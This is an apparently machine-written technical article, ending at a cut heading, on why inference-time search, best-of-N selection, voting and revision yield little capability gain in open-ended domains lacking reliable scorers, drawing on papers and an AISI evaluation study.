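# Domains where inference-time search and scaffolding have yielded little capability gain

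## What are inference-time search and scaffolding, and why do they need a scorer?

Inference-time search means using extra computation, after a language model has been trained, to generate, compare, combine or revise candidate answers. Scaffolding is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a sequence of steps. Neither changes the model itself. Search can help because a language model generates its words partly at random, so sending it the same request sixteen times will usually produce sixteen different texts, some better than others.

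The gains can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software issues from a collection called SWE-bench Lite. With one attempt per issue, it fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. The researchers call this share coverage. Coverage is useful in programming because automatic tests pick out the attempt that works. Without tests, a programmer would have little idea which of the 250 patches to use.

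No comparable test exists in creative writing, long-range forecasting, persuasion, research judgement or strategic planning, and extra search has often bought much less there.

### One maths problem and one short story

One example task is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5. The answer is 15, but it is easy to include strings such as 023 by mistake, which gives 21. Another task is to write a thousand-word story about a man who returns a library book forty years late.

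The simplest way to use more computation is longer reasoning, where the model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. This needs no second model, but the model has to judge its own steps. On the maths problem, it may notice that 023 is not a three-digit number. On the story, it may plan one ending and then switch to another, but it has no outside measure of which ending is better. Longer reasoning also does not always help. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell, because early mistakes carried forward.

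Best-of-N, also called reranking, means drawing N complete answers independently and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer can be a test, a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people or experts prefer. With N set to 16, answers to the maths problem are easy to score because a few lines of code can go through every number from 100 to 999 and count. That program is a verifier, a scorer reliable enough to tell good answers from bad ones on the task at hand. Here the check also solves the problem, but in other domains, such as formal proof, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Nobody can write such a program for the sixteen library-book stories, so a person or model has to judge which one is best.

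In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) took about 100 story premises, had one model write sixteen stories for each, and asked people to rank the sixteen. Different reward models then chose a story for each premise. One was the team's own, trained on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories, and people ranked its choice below a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases. This compares selectors with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them gained over keeping the first draft. A separate test better indicates how reliable the scorers are. Each had to find the preferred story among four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best existing scorer, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time and the new reward model 75.0%, while several general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing. The four stories mostly came from four different models, so they were probably easier to tell apart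 than sixteen drafts from a single model.

The human ranking in that experiment was the grader, the scorer that measures the final result rather than the one that chooses inside the search. If one scorer does both, the measured score can rise simply because the search has found more of what that scorer rates highly.

Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it does not need a scorer. If ten of the sixteen samples on the maths problem end in 15, four in 21 and two in something else, the vote returns the correct answer, 15. The method depends on the model giving the correct answer more often than any one wrong answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if 21 is the more likely output, the chance that the vote returns 15 goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

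Tree search needs a score earlier than the other methods do, because it branches on partial answers, scores each one and extends the more promising. Mathematics has process verifiers, which check a solution step by step, and outcome verifiers, which check only the final answer. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) catalogue dozens of both in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. The opening paragraph of a story is much harder to score, because its worth depends on what the writer does with it later. Tree search became famous through Go, where AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that Go, unlike ordinary text, divides naturally into steps and always ends in a win or a loss.

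In revision, the model drafts an answer, receives comments and rewrites. This tends to succeed when the comments include information from outside the model, such as a compiler error or a failed test. Welleck and colleagues report that Reflexion, a system that revises its own code, showed little or no gain when it could not run that code. They also find that a model which criticises its own reasoning often fails to improve it, probably because it cannot check whether its first answer was right. A story draft cannot be compiled or tested in this way, and although a good editor could provide useful comments, an editor is slower and more expensive than a test.

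Fusion writes one new answer from a pool of candidates instead of selecting one of them. *Thomson* (2026) includes a fusion prompt, used on legal reasoning among other tasks, for a text that "combines the strength of each of them". The model must still judge quality, since it has to recognise the strengths of each candidate. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier findings that fused answers are often copies of one of the inputs, in which case fusion amounts to selection.

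Scaffolds can chain these methods and add tools. Welleck and colleagues describe a story scaffold in which one model call writes an outline, a second fills in the sections and a third revises the result to fit a length limit. Code can check the length by counting words, but it can't check whether the ending is good.

### Headroom and oracle selection

Niu and colleagues separate the problem of generating candidates from that of recognising the best one, and note that no evaluator can select a good answer that isn't in the pool. Oracle selection means choosing the truly best candidate in the pool, using knowledge a real user would not have. Headroom is the gap between that candidate's quality and the expected quality of a single sample.

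*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidate answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Oracle selection, which always picks the best candidate, yields 0.90. A random pick yields about 0.74 on average, so the headroom for a scorer to improve on chance is 0.16. If the scorer gives all four the same mark, the average stays at 0.74 even though the system has generated four answers instead of one.

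Real scorers can miss most of the available improvement. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 and kept the highest-rated answer. This captured 21.0% of the improvement that oracle selection would have achieved over a random choice, using stored reference scores as a proxy for true quality. Two thirds of the pairwise comparisons were ties. So a small gain from search can mean that the pool of answers had little room for improvement or that the scorer missed most of it, and we can't tell which from the gain alone.

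### Why voting fails when no two good answers are alike

Without a scorer, a system can still vote among its answers, but only if it has a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. A crude rule can fail even on short factual answers by counting "2 hours" and "120 minutes", an example from V and colleagues, as different. *PRISM* (2026), which deals with training models where no checkable answer exists, lists the difficulty of reducing open-ended responses to a single answer as a primary problem for agreement-based methods. No two of the sixteen library-book stories will share their wording, so each gets one vote and the count can't pick a winner.

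The obvious fix is to count together stories that mean roughly the same thing. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tried this in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, using three models of two to three billion parameters. Their method turns each answer into a vector, groups nearby vectors, and returns the most central answer in the largest group. On maths, where the method compares only the final answers, it raised their main model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5% over 200 problems. On 120 open-ended prompts, which included brainstorming and creative writing, the largest gain for any model was 0.30 on a ten-point scale.

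The samples differed in wording but hardly at all in meaning, which is not quite the reason the library-book example suggests. On a typical open-ended prompt, about 97% of the main model's answers fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and varied only in which considerations they listed. The measure probably overstates the similarity, because it counts answers that share a template as alike even when their substance differs. Larger models may also behave differently. Making the sampling more random produced more variety, but it lowered quality by more than the vote raised it.

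Even with a better grouping method, agreement between stories would not be evidence of quality. In mathematics, agreement is evidence of correctness because sound derivations all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If eleven of the sixteen stories end with the librarian waiving the fine, that is evidence about the model's habits, and a reader might well prefer one of the other five.

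### What each domain lacks

Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, and others are the reverse. Solutions in all five domains are hard to check, though for different reasons.

Creative writing lacks an agreed standard. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people rated 200 story retellings, and an average rater's scores correlated at only 0.40 with the median of the other two. Scores from a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, correlated at 0.44 with the median of all three, so it was about as good a judge as a person, but still a noisy one. Training on human preferences helps to some extent. The best reward model in *LitBench* (2025) agreed with people's choices between stories 78% of the time. But such a model learns the average preference of the people who supplied the labels, and a reader with other preferences may be right to disagree with it.

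Forecasting has an agreed standard, which is whether the predicted event happens, but outcomes arrive too late to guide a search. A search needs scores within seconds or minutes, and sixteen forecasts about the year 2030 cannot be ranked against outcomes until 2030. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event that fails to happen does not refute a forecast of 70%.

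Strategic planning has the same delay. Also, an organisation that draws up sixteen plans and carries out one never learns how the other fifteen would have gone. A Go program, by contrast, can play each candidate move forward to the end of the game any number of times.

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their views before and after they read a message, and comparing them with people who read something else. But choosing the best of sixteen replies this way would take sixteen groups of readers, and researchers can't reuse a reader whose mind an earlier reply has changed. In practice, the search has to rely on a prediction of what will persuade.

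Research judgement means deciding which idea deserves the work, but the outcome can't be known until the work is done. This is less of a problem in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments to choose among candidates without running them all. Choosing by real validation scores instead of predicted ones gained 2.65 points, but the interval runs from −0.24 to 8.01, so it is unclear whether relying on predictions hurt performance. Broader research ideas have no validation score. *EvoGens* (2026) evolves such ideas over several generations. It groups the new ideas by meaning and keeps the highest-scoring one in each group, so if the scores are wrong, each generation starts from the wrong ideas.

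### The return to search and the level of capability

The return to inference compute is how much a fixed model's performance improves with more search. The level of capability is how well the model performs. A model can perform well and still gain nothing from more search, so a flat curve of performance against inference compute does not show that the model is weak.

How much a model gains from search is separate from how well it performs. On 50 maths problems tested by Ahmed and Elafifi, voting raised Llama-3.2-3B from 23% to 52% and Qwen2.5-3B from 59% to 74%. Llama gained nearly twice as much but still finished below Qwen's starting score. On open-ended prompts, all three of their models scored between 7.6 and 7.9 out of ten with a single sample, and the scores barely changed with more samples. Those scores may overstate quality, because the grader was a language model that marked about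 1.6 points higher than two human raters. Even a model that wrote better stories than most published authors would gain almost nothing from best-of-16 if its sixteen drafts were about equally good, or if the scorer could not tell which was best. Further training could also improve every draft and leave the gain from search near zero.

Inference-time search matters to safety evaluators because they try to estimate the best performance anyone could get out of a model, and someone with more computation may search harder than they did. If search adds little in some domain, a developer might offer the measured score as a rough upper bound in a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use). But that bound could fail as soon as someone builds a good verifier.

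## How much can extra samples gain when the scorer is weak?

Drawing more answers is a poor way to make up for a weak scorer, even though the scorer is better than chance. If quality and score both follow a bell curve, the expected gain depends much less on the number of answers than on the scorer's accuracy.

### The best-of-N formula

Suppose a model writes N drafts of the library-book story. Their quality averages μ with a standard deviation of σ, and a scorer gives each draft a mark. Let ρ be the correlation between mark and quality, which is 0 for a useless scorer and 1 for a perfect one. If mark and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), the quality of a draft splits into two parts:

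quality = μ + ρσz + σ√(1 − ρ²)e

Here z is the draft's mark, in standard deviations above or below the average mark, and e is everything about its quality that the mark misses. Both are standard normal variables, and they are independent. Best-of-N keeps the draft with the highest z. That choice has no effect on e, which still averages zero in the draft that wins. So the average improvement over a single draft is

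expected gain = ρ × σ × E[max of N standard normals]

where the last term is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The same step appears in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026), which analyses repeated choices among random options. The proof there splits each option into a part that determines the selection and an independent remainder that averages to zero.

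The formula gives these gains:

| Drafts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 (perfect scorer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17σ | 0.42σ | 0.85σ |
| 16 | 0.35σ | 0.88σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 0.50σ | 1.25σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 0.65σ | 1.62σ | 3.24σ |

With ρ = 0.2, choosing among 1,000 drafts gains about 0.65σ, which is less than a perfect scorer gains by choosing among three. On average, the chosen draft is about as good as one at the 74th percentile. More sampling adds little because the largest of N draws grows very slowly with N. It takes about 3,000 drafts to double the gain from 16, but doubling ρ doubles the gain at any N. A scorer with ρ = 0.4 gains 0.71σ from 16 drafts, more than the weaker scorer gains from 1,000.

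A perfect scorer captures all of the possible improvement, so under this model a weak scorer captures a share ρ of it, however many drafts there are. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible improvement, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.2, although its scores had far too many ties to follow a bell curve.

Both σ and ρ have to describe drafts that one model writes for one prompt. A scorer that gives high marks to stories on easy premises and low marks to stories on hard ones might correlate well with quality over a whole test set, yet be unable to rank sixteen drafts on the same premise. If the drafts are all about equally good, σ is close to zero.

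Without the bell-curve assumption, the gain can be large even when ρ is low. Imagine a scorer that marks ordinary drafts at random but always gives its top mark to the one draft in a thousand that is a masterpiece. Its correlation with quality over all drafts would be close to zero because masterpieces are rare, yet best-of-1,000 would find one about 63% of the time. Similarly, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that in reinforcement learning, however low the correlation between a stand-in reward and the true one, there is some task on which maximising an objective built from the stand-in leads to the best possible behaviour.

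### When the scorer only accepts or rejects

Many scorers give no marks and simply pass or fail an answer, as software tests do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep sampling until something passes. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. Let t be the true-positive rate, the chance that the scorer accepts a right answer, and f the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. So the accuracy of accepted answers is

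pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If 10% of attempts are right (p = 0.1), and the scorer accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), then out of 100 attempts it accepts all 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. About 53% of the accepted answers are therefore right. More attempts would not raise that percentage, because an answer that passes on the thousandth attempt is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first.

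Search still helps a great deal before it reaches this ceiling. A single attempt passes only 19% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts passes 88% of the time. Making ten attempts raises the share of such problems that the system answers correctly from 10% to about 46%, which leaves only about seven percentage points to gain.

A better scorer raises the ceiling. For programming tasks, *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial verifiers that reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of incorrect programs. If one program in ten were right and the verifiers never rejected a right one, the formula would put their ceilings at 13%, 18% and 31%. Even after a verifier rejected 75% of the wrong programs, most of the remaining programs would still be wrong. Rejecting 99% would raise the ceiling to 92%.

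Experiments with few attempts per problem can hide the effect of false positives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, compared with a scorer that never accepts a wrong answer, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate. If f is 0.001, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point, and the scorer looks perfect. But on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the same scorer limits the success rate to about 50%, and these are the problems on which people would want to make thousands of attempts. Scoring the same answer again helps less than one might hope because, as the paper points out, repeated verdicts on one candidate are not independent.

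Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They used the original tests to select programs, then graded the selected programs with a much larger hidden set of tests. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also converted every number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, so in many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

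The formula assumes a single task with a fixed p. On a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a program that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues counted 58% of tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are right, but only 58% of those that pass on the second, because a task whose first attempt failed is probably hard. On the third attempt, a passing program is more likely wrong than right. In the actual data, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

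These experiments cover only code and human-written tests. The algebra applies to any accept-or-reject scorer, but the numbers can't be assumed to hold for judges of stories or plans.

As the number of samples increases without limit, the gain keeps growing slowly in the first model but stops growing in the second. The difference comes from the scorer's highest marks. With graded marks, a larger pool lets the system choose a draft with a higher mark, and under the bell-curve assumption a higher mark always improves the odds that the draft is good. If a judge gives nine out of ten to half the drafts and never gives ten, the gain stops growing once the pool contains a nine, even though the marks are graded.

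### Overoptimisation

The highest marks can also go to bad answers. In the bell-curve model with ρ = 0.2, the winner among 1,000 drafts has a mark 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.65 above. Most of its high mark is scorer error, though quality does still rise. Overoptimisation is worse, because selecting harder mostly finds the scorer's errors and true quality stops rising or even falls. If a reward model gives extra credit for length, the longest of sixteen stories may well be the most fully developed, but the longest of ten thousand may repeat itself for pages.

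*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier simulations in which optimising a learned reward too hard made the true reward fall. The generator can also limit gains. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a result that the average reward from best-of-N may not keep rising with N when coverage is limited, which means roughly that the model seldom produces the best answers.

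The natural fix is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. All twenty-five were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models built from different language models disagreed on the best of sixteen answers more than half the time. Each also rated its own top choices higher than the others did, as would be expected if it had chosen them partly because of its own errors.

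Combining reward models improved the selection of samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, the summary that a single reward model chose beat an unselected one 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five that shared a starting model reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different starting models reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data graded these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model that had not seen that data also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models.

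The ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. When the researchers trained a chat model to score well with an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. These failures appeared during reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting behaviour than best-of-64 does, so reranking a few dozen answers may not fail as badly.

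The best-of-N formula accounts for both results. If five scorers each have ρ = 0.2 and their errors are independent, their average score has a ρ of about 0.42, which doubles the gain at any N. If their errors correlate with each other at 0.5, the average reaches only 0.25, and adding more such scorers would not raise it above 0.28. A panel of judges built from similar models may therefore select samples only slightly better than one judge.

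### Two ceilings for repeated sampling

Majority voting avoids the scorer's errors, but with enough samples it settles on the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. The proof assumes that the sampling settings stay fixed, that the order of the samples carries no information, and that each problem has a single most common answer.

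A small Llama model answered each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting, which picks the most common answer, reached 45% accuracy by about 64 attempts and hardly improved after that, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems. Only 20% of the problems had a right answer in more than half the attempts, but voting was also right on many others because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was still the most common.

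Some of the gap between 45% and 88% may come from lucky guesses. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) conjecture that coverage rises partly because the answers on standard benchmarks cluster on a few common values, so a model with enough attempts will sometimes guess the right one. They test this by comparing repeated sampling with a baseline that lists answers from most to least common in the training set.

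Bay and Yearick say at one point that the modal ceiling also limits best-of-N, but their proof covers only voting. Elsewhere they say that best-of-N with a reward model depends on how well the reward model ranks answers, which is the case the ρ formula describes. The modal ceiling does not apply to sixteen different stories, because none of them is more common than the others. It does apply to a vote on a yes-or-no forecast, though averaging probabilities is a different operation.

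Their correlation ceiling is easier to misread. It concerns how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, and it has nothing to do with picking an answer. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are easy and others are hard. If r is the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem, then n attempts carry as much information about average accuracy as

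n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. However large n gets, this never exceeds 1/r. Bay and Yearick found values of r between about 0.4 and 0.6 in the maths results that Brown and colleagues published, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should add problems instead of attempts.

The paper also uses ρ for this correlation between attempts, which is different from the correlation between score and quality. Once Bay and Yearick allowed for the difficulty of each problem, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007, so the attempts were practically independent for finding one good answer. The original correlation therefore does not imply that only two of sixteen drafts are useful. The calculation also assumes accurate marking. A marker that makes mistakes adds a separate error, which more attempts do not remove.

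### Training without a verifier

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove a theorem about training, though it sounds like a general limit on search without a verifier. They compare two ways of teaching a model to use a budget of H tokens (the word fragments it writes in) well. In the first, the model imitates n correct solutions from an expert. In the second, the model never sees the expert. Instead, an annotator labels n of the model's own attempts, a verifier learns from those labels, and the model then learns to score well with the verifier.

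The reward in the theorem is zero until the model reaches a correct solution, and one for every token of the budget after that. Quicker solutions therefore earn more, up to about H. The theorem also requires heterogeneity, meaning that the model's solutions to the same problem vary a lot in how many tokens they take, and anti-concentration, meaning that some fixed share of its attempts earn clearly more than its own average on that problem.

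Under these conditions, imitation falls short of the expert by an amount that scales as H/√n in the worst case, while the method with labels falls short by at most roughly H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays roughly constant, so quadrupling the budget about doubles the gap. Intuitively, an imitator has to copy solutions of very different lengths without knowing which are better, whereas a learner with labels can tell which of its own attempts to repeat.

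Experiments support this. On maths problems, best-of-N with a verifier beat S1, a model trained by imitation, across a range of compute budgets. Setlur and colleagues also found that their Llama models met both conditions.

The theorem assumes that the labels are correct, so it can't be used to estimate how well a weak scorer picks among sixteen stories. The lower bound for imitation is a worst case over possible experts and rewards, so imitation may do better on a particular task. The gap is measured in reward, which depends on speed as well as correctness, so √H is not a difference in the share of problems solved. Setlur and colleagues argue that with large budgets the labelled method would also solve more problems. For creative writing or strategic planning, the more natural reading is that a lack of reliable labels may hold back training as well as search.

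Results about reward models in training do not always carry over to best-of-N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and training against it can still be very slow, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the model being trained is likely to produce. Best-of-N would still pick the best answer with such a scorer, because it uses only the ranking.

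### Fusion, revision and tools

The best-of-N formula, the false-positive ceiling and the modal ceiling all describe choosing one answer from a pool of independent samples. Fusion, which combines samples into a new answer, can in principle beat the best candidate in the pool. If one draft of the library-book story has the best opening and another the best ending, a combined draft might beat both. None of the three results limits how good that combined draft could be, though fusion still depends on the model's own judgement of quality.

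Revision can get past this limit because it changes the pool of drafts being scored. Suppose a model writes sixteen drafts, a scorer with ρ = 0.2 picks one, and the model then writes sixteen variations on the winner. If the variations match the winner's quality on average, vary as widely as the first drafts, and are no harder to score, each round gains 0.35σ. Two rounds then gain 0.71σ from 32 drafts, more than the 0.65σ from choosing among 1,000 drafts in one round. These assumptions are generous, since variations may lose part of what made the winner good and may inherit whatever flaw the scorer mistook for a merit. Still, a flat best-of-N curve doesn't guarantee that several rounds of revision would also gain little. Stroebl and colleagues note that they did not test refining solutions that had passed or making the samples more diverse.

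Tools can change the inputs to the formulas. *T1* (2025), which gives small language models tools for checking answers, proves for a simple case that best-of-N becomes more accurate as the verifier marks down more of the wrong answers. The proof assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely, and it holds for any N of two or more. In the earlier example with p = 0.1, a tool that caught half of the false positives would raise the ceiling from 53% to 69%. A tool that doubled the model's solve rate but left the scorer alone would raise it to 71%. In programming, letting the model run its code can provide both kinds of tool, but the equivalent for writing novels or planning strategy is less obvious.

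## What happens when the same methods are run on checkable and open-ended tasks?

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, scaffold and budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoided this problem by running one scaffold on several kinds of task. Larger budgets raised scores a lot on exam questions and very hard mathematics, but hardly at all on medical advice or on a set of programming tasks that automatic tests can grade. The programming result shows that small gains from a larger budget don't by themselves show that a domain lacks a verifier.

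### One scaffold on five benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Four of its five main benchmarks have checkable answers. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many disciplines, and a language model compares each response with a known answer. The team left out its multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying every option. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, each with code that checks the solution. SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software, TerminalBench involves completing tasks on a command line, and both use tests to check the results.

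HealthBench Hard is closer to an open-ended task. For each medical conversation, physicians listed what a good reply should or should not do and assigned points to each item. GPT-4o-mini checks the reply against each item, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. The list still makes these replies easier to grade than a story or a strategic plan.

The scaffold let a model reason, use tools where the benchmark allowed them, and submit an answer. The model then received a standard prompt to refine that answer or try a different approach. It could submit up to 999 times within a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and it summarised its earlier work when the text grew too long. A run ended early if GPT-4o-mini judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

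Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the model received the same acknowledgement whether it was right or wrong. With feedback, it was told whether each submission was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned.

In both conditions, the researchers scored each run by its best submission. In the no-feedback condition, this is a form of oracle selection, so the results there are better than what a user would get.

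### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, the researchers estimated the largest budget that evaluators typically allow and measured how much performance rose beyond it. These are the averages over the six models and both feedback conditions:

| Benchmark | Grading | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Known answer | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
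| FrontierMath | Code | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tests | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Physicians' criteria | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The HealthBench gain is measured in points of average score, and the others are in percentage points of tasks solved. The two large gains are imprecise, with margins of ten or eleven points either way. FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so its gain amounts to solving about 1.4 more problems.

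The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold, while the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than doubled because evaluators already allow a large one. The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore weak evidence of what ten times the usual budget would do.

But most SWE-Bench Pro runs ended before they ran out of tokens. Without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. With feedback, 69% ended in a correct repair, only 0.3% used up the budget, and 31% ended in repetition even though a reliable verifier had marked the answer wrong.

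Repetition also explains much of the flat HealthBench curve. It ended every HealthBench run without feedback and 99.5% of those with feedback. In a subsample that the researchers marked again, HealthBench runs contained about three submissions each, compared with about ten on Humanity's Last Exam. Three is the fewest that could trigger the stopping rule. Most of the 10 million tokens probably went unused, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model actually used 600 times as many tokens on a medical question.

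The stopping rule may also have ended runs too early on this benchmark. GPT-4o-mini can judge two long pieces of medical advice equivalent even when they meet different items on the physicians' list. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others, and they treat weak gains as a property of their protocol, which another scaffold might change.

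Hacking tasks, which are also easy to check, gave the opposite result from SWE-Bench Pro. On 71 challenges where success means finding a hidden string, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that gains depend less on the domain than on whether a task lets a model use extra computation productively, such as by exploring further, revising, using tools or checking its own work.

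### Fourteen points from resubmitting

The same study reports that repeated submissions raised HealthBench performance by 14.2 points. This is compatible with the gain of 0.3 because the two figures use different scales. The 0.3 is a change in average score, while the 14.2 is the increase in the share of runs scoring above 0.38, from about 35% on their first submission to about 50% on their best. That threshold was the median of the runs' best scores, so about half the runs had to exceed it on their best submission.

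They also cover different parts of a run. The 0.3 includes only improvement after the first 16,000 tokens. By then nearly all runs had reached their best score, so most of the improvement from resubmitting had already happened.

The larger figure also depends on giving credit for the best submission. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or the last submission, which they consider closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model that found a correct repair kept it. That must refer to the last submission, because the first was well below the best there too. The researchers give no figures for these drops.

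Without feedback, scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench both rose by 12.7 points when the best submission counted. A user could get that gain on SWE-Bench Pro by taking the model's last answer, but on HealthBench someone would have to work out which answer was best. This is probably because models could run code on SWE-Bench Pro, which let them test a repair before replacing it, but had no tools on HealthBench. A small pilot suggests that, on some benchmarks, having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the gain lost by taking the last one.

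Some of the decline on HealthBench may be grading noise. When GPT-4o-mini marked the same answers a second time, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.87. On answers where two stronger models roughly agreed, its errors relative to their marks had a standard deviation of 0.24, which is large when the median best score is 0.38. Keeping the highest of several noisy marks favours answers that the grader happened to overrate, so a later answer of the same quality will tend to look worse.

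If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest mark among three equally good answers would be about 0.20 too high. The real effect is smaller because errors on the same question tend to be correlated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out because GPT-4o-mini marks too high about as often as too low. That holds for an average of many marks but not for the highest of several, so the 14.2 points are probably too high even as a measure of oracle selection. Noise can also hide real gains.

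### What feedback added

If a missing scorer were the only obstacle to search, supplying one should help most where a model cannot check its own work. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this prediction. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they had little way of discovering a mistake. Resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback, compared with 9.3 without. Feedback seems to have helped by keeping the models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer. It did not reduce the number of submissions they needed to reach a correct one.

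Feedback mattered less where models could test their own work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from resubmitting was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded, although it let models get most of their gain on TerminalBench within five submissions instead of fourteen.

A missing scorer cannot fully explain the flat curve on HealthBench. The models could not test their answers, but they received feedback from the same grader that produced the final score. This feedback had no clear effect on eventual success. After the first 16,000 tokens, the average score rose by only 0.5 points with feedback and 0.1 without. The form of the feedback may be part of the reason. A model can tell from a total such as 12 points out of 30 that something is missing, but not whether it forgot to ask about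 other medication or to recommend urgent care. A best-of-N system could still use the total to choose among finished answers, but the total gives little help with writing a better one.

McFadyen and colleagues offer three other possible reasons for the weak result. The grader may have been unable to detect further improvement, the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task, or the answers may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks. A model that never learned about a drug interaction is unlikely to work it out by thinking for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) concludes that extra computation at inference is not yet effective for tasks that depend on such knowledge. Factual questions are often easy to check against a reference work, so when extra computation doesn't improve the answers,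 a weak scorer need not be the cause.

Humanity's Last Exam also requires a lot of knowledge, and larger budgets raised scores on it by 8.3 points even without feedback. But a run received credit if any of its submissions was right, so part of that gain may come from lucky guesses.

### Ten short runs or one long one

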